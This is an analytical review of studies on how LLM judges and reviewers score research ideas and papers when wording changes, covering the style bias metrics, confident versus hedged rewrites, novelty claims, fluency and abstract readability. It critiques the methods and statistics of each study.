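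Four of the six judges are general-purpose models: Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.5-27B, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-V3.2. The number before "B" in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values it learns in training. The other two judges, OpenReviewer and AI-Scientist-Llama3.1-8B, are specialised for scientific review. OpenReviewer is a version of Llama-3.1-8B with further training on reviewing. All six scored novelty, feasibility, significance, rigour and clarity.

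### What the three metrics measure

The Style Bias Index (SBI) measures how much scores move when only style changes. Let J(p) be the score that a judge gives to version p of an idea on one criterion. Ji and colleagues define the index as

SBI(p) = E | [J(p) − J(plain)] − [J(paraphrase) − J(plain)] |,

where E is the average over all ideas and criteria. The second bracket is meant to remove the effect of rewording alone. But J(plain) appears once with a minus sign and once, after the second bracket opens, with a plus sign, so it cancels:

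SBI(p) = E | J(p) − J(paraphrase) |.

SBI is therefore the average absolute gap between a styled version and its paraphrase, and the plain version has no effect on it. Because the gap is absolute, SBI doesn't show whether a style raises or lowers scores. It is 0.5 if overconfident wording adds half a point to every idea, and also 0.5 if the wording adds half a point to half of the ideas and takes half a point from the rest. In the first case, every author can gain by sounding more confident. In the second, the judge is unreliable, but nobody can exploit it without knowing which ideas will benefit.

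The index also takes absolute values before averaging over the five criteria. If a verbose rewrite lowers clarity by one point and raises rigour by one, SBI is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 0)/5 = 0.4, although the average of the five scores does not change. SBI is therefore useful for finding bias in individual criteria, but it can overstate the effect on a proposal's total score.

Noise enters SBI in full. A judge with no style bias and σ = 0.5 on each criterion would have an expected SBI of 0.56. Turning off the randomness in the judge's answers would not bring the floor to zero, because a judge may still react to incidental differences between two neutral sentences. If such differences add a standard deviation of w, the floor becomes

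2√(σ² + w²)/√π.

A researcher could estimate this floor directly by writing a second neutral paraphrase of each idea and calculating SBI between the two paraphrases. SciStyleBench has only one paraphrase per idea, so it does not offer this comparison.

The other two metrics measure whether a judge recognises better substance. For the Substance Recognition Rate (SRR), each pair contains a stronger version a and a weaker version b: enriched against plain, plain against hollow, or plain against flawed. The rate is

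SRR = (number of pairs in which J(a) > J(b)) / (number of pairs).

The Adversarial Win Rate (AWR) has the same form, but the stronger idea has plain wording and the weaker one has persuasive wording:

AWR = (number of pairs in which J(strong, plain) > J(weak, persuasive)) / (number of pairs).

Both formulas require the stronger version to score strictly higher, so ties count as failures. This makes 0.5 a misleading benchmark for guessing. Suppose a judge ranks 50 of 100 pairs correctly, ranks 10 incorrectly and gives equal scores in the other 40. Its SRR is 0.50, the same as for a judge that guesses every time and never ties, even though the first judge ranked 83% of its untied pairs correctly. Reporting the share of ties would distinguish the two judges. So would counting each tie as half a success, which would give the first judge 0.70 and the guesser 0.50.

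The three metrics need to be read together, because a judge that gives every proposal a 6 has a perfect SBI of 0 but also an SRR and AWR of 0. OpenReviewer came close to this when it had the fixed collection of papers, with an SBI of 0.078 and an SRR and AWR of exactly 0. A judge that scored weaker ideas higher could also have an SRR of 0, but its scores would differ between versions. The very low SBI therefore makes near-identical scores the more likely explanation, and Ji and colleagues call this score collapse. Without any literature, OpenReviewer had an SBI of 0.494, an SRR of 0.16 and an AWR of 0.61. With the collection included, the input was a short idea followed by a long list of abstracts, which may have been too unlike the papers OpenReviewer had learned to review.

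### How the judges scored the 600 ideas

The study also tests SciStyleExtractor, a module that warns a judge about a text's style. The figures here are for direct judging, without the module or any other correction. The table gives each general-purpose judge's average over the three literature conditions.

| Judge | SBI (lower is better) | SRR (higher is better) | AWR (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
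| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.639 | 0.800 | 0.900 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.979 | 0.143 | 0.117 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.278 | 0.457 | 0.567 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.369 | 0.617 | 0.633 |
| Average of all four | 0.566 | 0.504 | 0.554 |
| Average without Llama-3.1-8B | 0.429 | 0.624 | 0.700 |

Ji and colleagues conclude from the four-judge averages that direct judging is sensitive to style and poor at recognising substance, but one weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, has a large influence on that conclusion. Without literature, it had an SRR of 0.02 and an AWR of 0.01, far below what guessing would produce unless nearly all its comparisons were ties. Yet its SBI was 1.354, so its scores on the individual criteria varied a lot. It may have given every version nearly the same overall score while its criterion scores varied, but the published results are not enough to confirm this. Excluding this model lowers the average SBI by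 about a quarter and raises both average success rates by more than 0.1.

Unexpectedly, the smallest of the remaining judges, Qwen3.5-4B, recognised stronger substance most often but also reacted most to style. The larger Qwen3.5-27B had less than half the SBI of Qwen3.5-4B and a much lower SRR. The larger model may spread its scores less, which would reduce its response to both style and substance and produce more ties. Dividing each judge's SBI by the standard deviation of its scores across the 600 ideas would make the comparison fairer.

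The success rates are also less precise than they appear. For SRR and AWR, what the paper labels standard errors equal p(1 − p)/100, where p is the reported rate, which is the square of the standard error for 100 comparisons. For an SRR of 0.51, the paper gives 0.0025, but the standard error would be √0.0025 = 0.05, which implies a 95% margin of about ±0.10. Every rate in the main results is a multiple of 0.01, which also suggests 100 comparisons for each judge and condition, although the benchmark contains 600 ideas.

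#### Clarity and feasibility moved most

Clarity scores changed by an average of 1.185 points and feasibility scores by 0.702. If these averages cover the same judges and conditions as the overall SBI of 0.566, the average changes for the other three criteria add up to only 5 × 0.566 − 1.185 − 0.702 = 0.943 points, or about 0.31 each. Clarity would then contribute 42% of the index, and some change in clarity scores is legitimate.

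The overall SBI of 0.566 is weak evidence of style bias on its own, because an unbiased judge with σ = 0.5 would be expected to produce almost the same value, 0.56. But if noise were equally large on every criterion, it could explain at most about 0.31 points of the change on any of them. The rest of the change in clarity and feasibility scores would need another cause, and the changes in style are the obvious candidate. This argument fails if judges are much less consistent on clarity and feasibility than on the other criteria, which repeated scoring would reveal.

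The average absolute change in feasibility combines increases and decreases, which may have different causes. A visionary version might look less feasible because it appears to promise more, while a verbose version might look more feasible because its plan seems more detailed.

#### Relevant literature did not help the judges recognise substance

The average SBI across the four general-purpose judges fell from 0.73 without literature to 0.64 with the fixed collection and 0.32 with papers retrieved for each idea. Access to literature might anchor a judge's scores in facts about the field, but Llama-3.1-8B, whose SBI dropped from 1.354 to 0.165, accounts for nearly three quarters of the fall from 0.73 to 0.32.

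Without Llama-3.1-8B, SBI fell less, from 0.53 to 0.38, and the judges became worse at recognising substance. Their average SRR fell from 0.71 without literature to 0.55 with retrieved papers, and their AWR fell from 0.77 to 0.63. Ji and colleagues write that retrieval brought limited gains on these two metrics, but in their table both decline on average, with or without Llama-3.1-8B.

DeepSeek-V3.2 changed the most. Its SBI fell from 0.487 to 0.202, its SRR from 0.76 to 0.40 and its AWR from 0.75 to 0.42. With 100 comparisons, the declines in SRR and AWR are too large to attribute to chance, but the drop in Qwen3.5-27B's SRR from 0.51 to 0.42 could easily be chance. DeepSeek-V3.2 may have moved towards the same collapse as OpenReviewer, whose scores were so close together that neither style nor substance made much difference.

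The retrieval procedure may have helped limit how much the novelty scores differed between versions of an idea. The ideas come from published papers, and a search for an idea's question, method and key concepts is likely to find its source paper. The researchers describe removing duplicates and ranking the results by relevance, but not excluding the source paper. If the judge saw that paper's abstract, every version of the idea could have looked unoriginal.

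#### Style changed which ideas reached the top

To see whether these changes would affect selection, Ji and colleagues ranked all 600 ideas in their plain versions and again in each style, then compared the top-ranked ideas. Membership changed by 4.6% in the top 5 and by 15.9% in the top 30. If these rates are shares of the places on each list, the top 5 would lose one idea in roughly every four comparisons, and the top 30 would lose about five ideas in each comparison.

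Part of this turnover would probably occur even if the judge scored the plain versions twice. A small random change in score can move an idea across the cut-off if it was already near it. Many of the 600 ideas may be close in quality, since all of them had already led to conference papers. Ranking the same plain texts a second time would show how much turnover to subtract.

In another respect, the test underestimates the effect of style, because each ranking puts all 600 ideas in the same style. If a judge added exactly one point to every visionary proposal, the order would stay the same and turnover would be zero. But in a real competition with that judge, an author who was the only one to use visionary wording would gain a full point over everyone else. Turnover therefore measures how unevenly a style affects different ideas, while a single author's advantage depends on the average signed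 change.

#### Unreported settings and untested models

Ji and colleagues plot average score changes against changes in rank, but they do not report the signed change for each style, which is the most important missing result. Their results show that restyled ideas receive different scores, but not whether overconfident or visionary wording raises those scores.

Comparing AWR with SRR gives only weak evidence about the effect of persuasive wording. If such wording strongly favoured weak ideas, judges should succeed less often when the weak idea has it. Excluding Llama-3.1-8B, AWR was higher than SRR in eight of the nine combinations of judge and literature condition. This counts against a large general advantage for persuasive but weak proposals, but doesn't rule out a smaller one, because the two metrics use different pairs and the difference in substance may be larger in the AWR pairs.

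The paper also omits the scoring scale. An average change of 0.566 would be 14% of the range on a 1-to-5 scale but only 6% on a 1-to-10 scale. The paper does not report the sampling settings either, which control how random a judge's answers are. Noise could therefore account for anything from almost none of the SBI to a large part of it. Publishing the scale, the settings and one repeated set of scores would resolve much of this uncertainty without any new rewrites of the ideas.

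None of the six judges was a 2026 frontier model. ChatGPT and Kimi were used only in a separate check of the rewrites, where their rankings correlated with human rankings at 0.88 and 0.81 (1 means an identical order). Macharla Vasu et al. and Li et al. tested newer proprietary models, including GPT-5.5, but on complete papers instead of research ideas.

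## Confidence, novelty claims and fluency: tests on complete papers

LLM reviewers tend to score a complete paper higher when its wording is more confident. Two studies of ICLR 2026 conference submissions measured the size of this effect. Unlike the study of research ideas, both report whether each kind of rewrite raised or lowered scores.

### Confident and hedged versions of 504 papers

Macharla Vasu and colleagues drew 12 accepted and 12 rejected papers from each of the conference's 21 subject areas. Six LLM reviewers read one version of a paper at a time, wrote a full review and gave an overall rating from 1 to 10. The researchers counted a rating of 5 or more as an acceptance.

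| Reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Hedged version scored higher | Ratio | Accepted only when confident | Accepted only when hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 2.7 | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 7.0 | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 1.3 | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 6.0 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 3.7 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
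| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 2.9 | 19.6% | 7.9% |

All six reviewers favoured the confident versions, and none of the results is likely to be due to chance. However, the ratios are a poor measure of the size of the effect. GPT-5.5 and GLM 4.7 have similar ratios, but GPT-5.5 gave both versions the same rating in 72% of cases, and its average ratings differed by only 0.14 points, compared with 0.78 for GLM 4.7.

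Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted about 106 papers only in their confident version and about 14 only in their hedged version. Its average rating was 4.6 for the confident versions and 4.2 for the hedged ones, on either side of the acceptance threshold, so a small change in rating often changed the decision. Gemma 3 and Qwen3 VL strongly preferred confident wording too, but they rated nearly everything well above the threshold, so their decisions almost never changed.

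Strong papers were not clearly less affected by confident wording. All six reviewers favoured the confident versions of both accepted and rejected papers, and only Gemini 3.5 Flash's preference among rejected papers was too small to rule out chance.

Confident wording changed the reviewers' assessment of the science. They also rated soundness, significance, evidence and clarity separately, from 1 to 4. All six gave confident versions higher scores more often for soundness, significance and evidence, but only three did so for clarity. If confident prose scored higher simply because it was easier to follow, the clarity score should account for most of the difference.

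Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the strongest preference for confident wording, and its ratings of the original papers were also the closest to those of human reviewers. Its agreement with the average human rating was 0.882, on a scale where 1 means identical ratings, compared with 0.835 for individual human reviewers. An organisation that chose its LLM reviewer by agreement with human scores would have chosen the model most affected by confident wording.

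### Fluent English made little difference

The same researchers rewrote each paper to resemble the English of a native or a non-native speaker. The native-like versions used a wider range of vocabulary, stock academic phrases and sentence structures. Both versions remained grammatical and suitable for publication.

Native-like versions received the higher score 0.9 to 1.3 times as often as non-native-like ones, and none of the six differences was statistically significant. Four reviewers gave native-like versions the higher clarity score 1.3 to 2.1 times as often, while scores for soundness, significance and evidence hardly changed. This is close to how an unbiased reviewer would behave, since clarity is the criterion that writing should affect.

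The rewrites might have been too subtle to reveal a bias. To check, Macharla Vasu and colleagues told the reviewers to give substantial weight to linguistic style and repeated the test on 126 papers. The ratio in favour of native-like writing rose to 6.8 for GPT-5.5, 4.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 2.9 for Gemma 3 and 2.2 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. These four models could evidently detect the difference but normally gave it little weight. Qwen3 VL and GLM 4.7 showed no significant preference even with this instruction, so their original results are weaker evidence that they ignore fluency.

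The researchers also combined the two kinds of rewrite for the same 126 papers, comparing a confident version in non-native-like English with a hedged version in native-like English. All six reviewers favoured the confident version more often, and the difference was significant for four of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the confident version higher for 24% of papers and the hedged version higher for 4%.

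When both versions had the same level of confidence, only one of twelve comparisons showed a significant preference for native-like English. GPT-5.5 favoured it when both versions were written confidently (p = 0.017). If fluency had no effect and the twelve tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 46% (1 − 0.95¹²), so this result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

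The finding is reassuring for researchers who write correct but plain English. It does not cover papers with grammatical errors, because the experimenters deliberately kept such errors out of both versions.

### Six rhetorical features in 120 papers

Li and colleagues selected 20 papers from each of six bands of human ratings, so the sample ran from very weak to very strong submissions. Their 4,200 versions are the 120 originals, 2,880 rewrites that each change one feature, and 1,200 that change all six features in the direction expected to help. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the rewrites. The reviewers were GPT-5.5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen 3.5 Flash.

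The table shows the average change in rating from the original paper, on a ten-point scale. Each average covers both rewriters, all five reviewers, and both standard and strict review instructions. The gap is the difference between the two versions.

| Feature | "Positive" version | Change | "Negative" version | Change | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence framing | Emphasises favourable comparisons | +0.289 | Plays them down | −0.303 | 0.592 |
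| Novelty stance | Claims novelty assertively | +0.187 | Claims it cautiously | −0.353 | 0.540 |
| Scope framing | Describes a broad scope | +0.136 | Keeps to the settings tested | −0.289 | 0.425 |
| Contribution salience | Puts contributions up front | +0.192 | Works them into the text | +0.049 | 0.143 |
| Technical register | Formal | +0.142 | Plain | +0.034 | 0.108 |
| Vocabulary and syntax | Sophisticated | +0.017 | Simple | +0.006 | 0.011 |

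Evidence framing, novelty stance and scope changed scores the most, and all three concern what the authors claim. For each feature, the positive version scored higher on average than the negative version for more than 100 of the 120 papers. The share of ratings of 6 or more was also higher for the positive version, by 13 percentage points for evidence framing, 12 for novelty stance and 9 for scope.

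Sophisticated vocabulary and syntax made almost no difference to scores, which agrees with the fluency results for the 504 papers. The studies used different rewriters and mostly different reviewers, so this agreement is fairly strong evidence that elaborate English does little to raise the scores current models give to otherwise competent papers.

In both studies, evidence framing and novelty stance also affected the ratings for contribution and soundness more than the rating for presentation.

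The evidence-framing result needs the most caution because the rewriter could also reinterpret the results, so some of the gain may come from stronger claims about the same numbers rather than from style. A higher score would still be a failure of review, because a reviewer with the full paper could have checked those claims against the reported results.

Changing evidence framing alone raised scores more than making all six positive changes together. When Opus 4.8 rewrote the papers, ratings rose by an average of 0.440 with evidence framing alone and 0.376 with all six changes. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 0.137 and 0.033. Each change may be weaker when the rewriter makes all six at once, or some of the changes may interfere with one another.

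A second round of rewriting by Opus 4.8 increased the average gain under standard instructions from 0.289 to 0.410, and a third added little. On average, the second rewrite helped no more when the rewriter was shown a review of its first attempt than when it was not. An author could raise a paper's score somewhat by having it rewritten more than once, without learning anything about its weaknesses.

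### A reviewer that marked down nearly every rewrite

Claude Sonnet 5 responded differently from the other reviewers. The two rewriters each changed six features in two directions, giving 24 comparisons with the originals under standard instructions. The average rating it gave fell in 23 of them and rose by 0.02 in the other, where Opus 4.8 had made the technical language more formal.

These 24 results are not fully independent, because they all use the same reviews of the 120 originals. If those reviews had been generous by chance, every rewrite would have looked worse. Chance is an unlikely explanation, however, because the average fall was 0.22 points. If this model's ratings vary about as much as those of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the average for 120 papers would typically be off by only 0.49/√120 = 0.045 points. The fall was almost the same, at 0.20, with strict instructions and a separate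 set of reviews of the originals.

Even so, Claude Sonnet 5 rated assertive claims of novelty higher than cautious ones. When GPT-5.5 did the rewriting, Sonnet 5's average rating fell by 0.15 for the assertive versions and 0.47 for the cautious ones. With Opus 4.8 rewriting, the falls were 0.06 and 0.50. Testing only assertive rewrites would have shown a slight penalty for assertive claims, but not that they scored 0.32 to 0.44 points above cautious ones.

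The reason for the general fall is unknown. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also rated original papers above both kinds of rewrite in the confidence study, where the removal of references to appendices could explain the difference. That does not explain the lower scores from Claude Sonnet 5, because Li and colleagues checked that every cross-reference survived. A preference for text from related models does not explain them either, because Claude Sonnet 5 also marked down rewrites by Opus 4.8, another Claude model.

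### Do reviewers reward boldness or punish caution?

Most authors can gain points by sounding more certain if reviewers reward boldness, but they gain little if reviewers instead penalize caution, which lowers the scores of unusually cautious authors.

Comparing each version with the original paper can show which is happening, and Macharla Vasu and colleagues did this for all 504 papers.

| Reviewer | Original's average rating | Confident minus original | Hedged minus original |
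|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.55 | +0.07 | −0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.68 | −0.10 | −0.51 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.29 | −0.55 | −0.77 |
| Gemma 3 | 7.12 | +0.12 | −0.39 |
| Qwen3 VL | 8.02 | 0.00 | −0.31 |
| GLM 4.7 | 6.28 | −0.16 | −0.94 |

All six reviewers rated the hedged versions significantly below the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 rated the confident versions significantly above them. At first sight, hedging lowers scores much more than confident wording raises them.

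But the effect of rewriting itself could change this conclusion. If rewriting alone lowers a paper's score from Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 0.10 points, confident wording has no effect and hedging lowers the score by 0.41. If rewriting alone lowers the score by 0.30, confident wording raises it by 0.20 and hedging lowers it by 0.21. The study has no neutral paraphrase, so we can't tell from its comparisons with the originals which is right.

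The hedged versions also differ from the originals much more than the confident versions do. They contain 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, while the originals contain only 1.5, so a confident rewrite has little to delete. Reviewers could be equally sensitive to added and removed hedges and still lower the hedged versions' scores much more than they raise the confident versions' scores.

#### Separating hedges from boosters

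A further test on the 504 papers used rules to edit hedges and boosters separately. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of papers that scored higher after editing, then the percentage that scored lower.

| Edit | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add hedges to the confident version | 7 / 23 | 6 / 39 | 26 / 40 |
| Remove boosters from the confident version | 14 / 15 | 14 / 23 | 28 / 31 |
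| Add boosters to the hedged version | 7 / 21 | 12 / 23 | 22 / 37 |

Adding hedges lowered the scores that all three reviewers gave. These edited papers had about half as many hedges as the fully hedged versions, yet the results were as lopsided as in the main comparison. Removing boosters had a significant effect only for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These results suggest that hedges explain most of the preference for confident papers.

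In the third edit, all three reviewers lowered a hedged paper's score after boosters were added, which does not fit a simple preference for confidence. The boosters may have contradicted the existing hedges, as in "this clearly may reduce errors", or the rules may have placed the boosters awkwardly. Awkward placement could also explain part of the fall in scores after hedges were added.

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash marked down added boosters almost as often as added hedges, so for these two reviewers the test can't separate a penalty for doubt from a penalty for clumsy sentences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowered scores much more often for added hedges (39%) than for added boosters (23%), so it probably does penalize hedging. However, the rules added about three times as many hedges as boosters, which could account for some of the difference.

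#### What the six-feature study adds

The results for 120 papers offer a rough substitute for the missing paraphrase. Rewriting vocabulary and syntax raised scores by 0.017 in one direction and 0.006 in the other, so rewriting alone may add about 0.01 points. With that amount subtracted, an assertive novelty stance raises scores by 0.18 points and a cautious one lowers them by 0.36. The corresponding rise and fall are 0.12 and 0.30 for scope, and 0.28 and 0.31 for evidence framing.

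The effect of rewriting alone could be larger than the estimated 0.01 points. Rewrites that made contributions more salient and rewrites that made them less salient both raised scores, by 0.12 on average. If rewriting alone adds that much, assertive novelty claims raise scores by only 0.07 points and cautious ones lower them by 0.47. With either estimate, caution about novelty and scope lowers scores more than boldness raises them. As with hedges, the originals may already have been close to the assertive end, which would leave the rewriter more room to tone claims down than to strengthen them.

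An author whose paper is worded about as confidently as the average ICLR submission has little to gain from stronger wording, and may lose points with some reviewers by having a model rewrite the paper at all. An author who hedges far more than average could lose between a tenth of a point and almost a full point, depending on the reviewer. These conclusions hold whether or not the reviewers are more sensitive in one direction than the other.

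### Cautious wording helps when a model only checks a claim

The penalty for caution is odd because the reviewers' instructions defined the evidence criterion as whether the experiments convincingly support the claims. A cautious claim needs less support than a bold one, so if two versions of a paper report the same experiments, the cautious version should receive an equal or higher evidence score. Yet all six reviewers tended to score it lower.

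Language models don't always respond to caution this way. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026) gave 11 open-weight models, with 2 to 38 billion parameters, one claim at a time with a table or figure from a scientific paper, and asked whether the evidence supported or refuted the claim. They ran each model ten times per claim and recorded how often it answered "support".

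Rewriting a claim more cautiously made all 11 models more likely to accept it. One rewrite changed "46.6% of participants" to "approximately 46.6% of participants". On average, the probability of a "support" answer rose by 0.04 for claims that the evidence supported and by 0.06 for claims that it refuted. Inserting a single cautious word had a smaller effect in the same direction. For most models, overall accuracy did not fall significantly.

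Part of this shift is reasonable, because "approximately 46.6%" is compatible with more values than "46.6%". Four researchers who checked a sample of rewrites judged that 81.8% kept the original meaning, but they often disagreed about which ones had changed. The shift for refuted claims is still a potential weakness, since an author could make a false claim slightly more acceptable by softening it.

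Wu and colleagues also asked a model to reword claims to make them more convincing to reviewers. For 6 of the 11 models that compared claims with the data, this significantly lowered the probability of accepting supported claims, by up to 0.065.

This contrast suggests that the penalty for hedging depends on the task. A model judging overall merit may treat an author's confidence as a sign of quality, but when it checks a single claim against specific evidence, weaker wording makes the claim easier to accept. This explanation is tentative because the claim-checking study used smaller models and single sentences. A direct test would give the same models both tasks with the same papers.

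### What carries over to proposals

Evidence framing had the largest effect on papers, but it is the least relevant to proposals, especially one-paragraph ideas, because they usually have no results to frame. A grant application may report a pilot study, however, and an applicant could describe a small gain as a reliable one, so some of the effect may remain.

Novelty stance and scope framing carry over more directly to proposals, since most proposals claim to be new and many describe how widely their results would apply. Both could affect scores more than they do in papers, because a judge of a proposal has no results to check a broad claim against. But proposals also receive feasibility scores, which neither study of papers collected. A broad scope might raise a proposal's significance score and lower its feasibility score, leaving the total about the same.

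The results for hedges are the hardest to transfer to proposals. The hedged papers had 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, and a 150-word idea reaches that rate with about two, as in "this may reduce errors and could extend to other languages". In a paper, repeated hedging about completed experiments is unusual and may suggest that the authors doubt their own results. Such doubt is usually justified in a proposal, so a judge should penalise hedges less there, but a judge that treats confidence as a general sign of quality would penalise them just as much.

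Direct tests on proposals leave the question open. *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (2026) deliberately damaged grant proposals to test whether LLM reviewers would notice. The reviewers missed almost all of the damage to clarity, although human reviewers often complain about unclear proposals. The study's explanation is that language models learn to fill gaps and resolve ambiguities without questioning them. This fits the small effect of fluency on papers, since a model that can make sense of muddled wording is unlikely to penalise plain English. The study did not vary confidence, so it doesn't show how the same reviewers would respond to "may" or "groundbreaking".

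The closest test is by Ji and colleagues and includes an overconfident version and a version with stronger novelty claims for each of 600 research ideas. It doesn't report whether each style raised or lowered scores, and it has no hedged version, so it can't show whether judges of ideas give higher scores for boldness or lower scores for caution.

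## Length, jargon and promotional language, compared with human reviewers

The rewriting experiments on complete papers hardly changed length or reading difficulty, so they can't show how a judge responds to a proposal that is twice as long or full of technical terms. Most of the evidence on length and jargon comes from correlations across the abstracts of published articles. A one-paragraph idea resembles an abstract because the judge sees only a summary, but only the abstract can report results.

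### Length and reading difficulty in 99,277 abstracts

In the Research Excellence Framework (REF), the UK's national research assessment, expert panels rate universities' submitted work on a four-point scale. In *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, Kousha and Thelwall (2026) used 99,277 journal articles from the 2021 round to test whether the style of an abstract correlated more strongly with ChatGPT's scores than with human ones. They gave ChatGPT only titles and abstracts, and averaged repeated scores from GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini, released in 2024 and 2025.

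The human scores are the study's main weakness, because no ratings of individual articles survive from the REF. For the full set, the researchers gave each article the average rating of the department that submitted it. They also had individual scores for 500 articles in each of six health and life science fields, but these were estimates by just one of the two researchers.

The main measure of difficulty was the Flesch–Kincaid Grade Level, which estimates how many years of US schooling a reader needs:

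grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59.

Adding 0.1 syllables to the average word raises the Flesch-Kincaid grade about as much as adding three words to every sentence. Technical terms therefore raise the grade quickly, but so does writing "utilisation" instead of "use". The formula can't distinguish necessary terminology from needlessly long words.

The table gives rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and show how closely two measures put the articles in the same order.

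| Field (500 articles each) | Grade level and ChatGPT score | Grade level and human score | Words per sentence and ChatGPT score | Words per sentence and human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical medicine | 0.329 | 0.124 | 0.306 | 0.150 |
| Public health | 0.218 | 0.037 | 0.233 | 0.071 |
| Allied health professions | 0.291 | 0.072 | 0.239 | 0.077 |
| Psychology | 0.294 | 0.137 | 0.208 | 0.075 |
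| Biological sciences | 0.058 | 0.019 | 0.030 | −0.005 |
| Agriculture | 0.342 | 0.168 | 0.188 | 0.055 |

ChatGPT's scores correlated more strongly with difficulty than human scores did in all six fields. In clinical medicine, if both measures follow a normal distribution, the harder of two randomly chosen abstracts would receive the higher ChatGPT score about 61% of the time and the higher human score about 54% of the time. With 500 articles, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.045, so the gap for grade level in biological sciences could easily be chance, but the gaps in the other five fields are too large for that.

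Across 34 REF fields, ChatGPT's scores rose significantly with reading grade level in 23 and fell in one. The departmental averages of the experts' scores rose in nine and fell in six, including modern languages (−0.163) and philosophy (−0.112). In engineering, the correlation with grade level was 0.215 for ChatGPT and 0.073 for the experts. In chemistry, it was 0.212 for ChatGPT and 0.083 for the experts. ChatGPT's scores correlated most consistently with word length, with a significant positive correlation in 28 fields.

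The relationship between abstract length and score, by contrast, varied by field. Longer abstracts tended to get higher ChatGPT scores in 22 fields, including history (0.218) and philosophy (0.214), but lower scores in seven, including clinical medicine (−0.311) and biological sciences (−0.188). The departmental averages correlated significantly with length in 15 fields, and in 12 of those, longer abstracts tended to have lower averages.

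### Why the correlations don't settle the cause

An ambitious study may need a more technical abstract. A model that scored research accurately would then give difficult abstracts higher scores, even if difficulty itself had no effect. The human scores offer a partial check, because if difficulty merely accompanied quality, they should rise with difficulty as steeply as the model's scores do. They rise less steeply, so Kousha and Thelwall suspect a bias, though they stress that they did not test cause and effect.

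Random error in the human scores could also produce a gap. If difficulty truly had the same relation to both scores, and ChatGPT's averaged scores contained no error, then

human correlation = ChatGPT correlation × √R,

where R is the share of the variation in the human scores that is not error. In clinical medicine √R would have to be 0.124/0.329 = 0.38, so R would be 0.14, and error would make up 86% of the variation. That seems too much even for a single reader. It is more plausible for the departmental averages, which erase every difference between articles from the same department. But error only pulls a correlation towards zero, so it can't easily explain why the averages fell with difficulty in six fields while ChatGPT's scores did so in only one.

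A preference for certain kinds of research is harder to rule out. An abstract about viral gene expression has longer words than one about a student survey. A model that scored molecular biology above surveys would give higher scores to abstracts that are harder to read, but rewording an abstract would not raise its score.

### Do models favour fashionable subjects?

In *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, Thelwall (2026) had two open-weight models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Google's Gemma 3 27B, score 73,489 articles from 15 health and life science journals, published between 2020 and 2023. He tested which words appeared more often in the titles and abstracts of articles scoring above the median. GPT-OSS-120B gave higher scores to work on viruses, genes and cells, and lower scores to work involving patients, students and questionnaires. Many of these differences also appeared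 among articles in the same journal, so the journals' differing standards can't explain all of them.

The study has no human scores, and the pattern may partly reflect quality as experts judge it. Thelwall notes that surveys, education studies and clinical research with patients also seem to get lower scores from experts.

Covid-19 and machine learning were fashionable topics in those years, but GPT-OSS-120B did not seem to reward articles for covering them. Covid-19 articles were among its lowest-scoring groups, although virus research in general scored highest, and machine learning scored low within the journal *Cancers*. Gemma 3 27B rated machine learning relatively higher, so at least one of the two models must have a topic bias. A fashionable subject that helps with one model may therefore not help with another.

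Sometimes a model may penalise a subject for sounding negative. *LLM-REVal* (2025), a study of LLM reviewers and complete papers, found that *LLM-REVal* (2025)

 reviewers tended to undervalue research on bias, fairness and limitations, including work that human experts considered valuable. Positive framing of similar subjects tended to bring disproportionately high scores, so tone may account for part of what looks like a dislike of the topic.

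The strongest pattern in the 15 journals concerned wording. "We" appeared in 55.5% of the abstracts and titles that GPT-OSS-120B scored above the median and in 39.1% of the rest, while "novel" appeared in 12.0% and 6.1%. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, searched the abstracts of 99,245 REF articles for 282 three-word phrases that claim novelty. Articles containing one had higher average ChatGPT scores in all four of the REF's broad subject groups. Those articles may simply be more novel, but in the experiments on complete papers, assertive novelty claims raised scores even when the research stayed the same.

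### What the controlled rewrites leave open

No such experimental evidence exists for reading difficulty, because richer vocabulary and syntax had almost no effect in the rewritten papers. But the rewrites by Macharla Vasu and colleagues were mild. The native-like versions scored 17.4 on the Gunning Fog index, another estimate of the years of schooling a reader needs, and the non-native-like versions scored 16.8. Abstracts by different authors surely differ by more than 0.6 years.

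Several explanations for the REF correlations remain. Topic preference is probably the most important, because the differences between subjects were so large. The format of abstracts may also contribute, particularly in medicine, where journals often require headings such as "Objectives" and "Methods". In the 15 journals, these words were among the clearest markers of a low score. Structured abstracts may be longer and have shorter sentences, which would help explain why ChatGPT's scores in clinical medicine fell as abstracts got longer and rose as sentences got longer.

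It is also possible that models reward difficult prose, but only when the difference in difficulty is large or when they can't see the full text. GPT-OSS-120B rated machine learning articles relatively higher from their titles and abstracts than from their full texts. Thelwall suggests that a model that can't assess complex methods may guess that they are good because the description is extensive. A judge of proposals often has only the description. Researchers could test this explanation by rewriting the same abstracts several grade levels up and down and having the same models score them.

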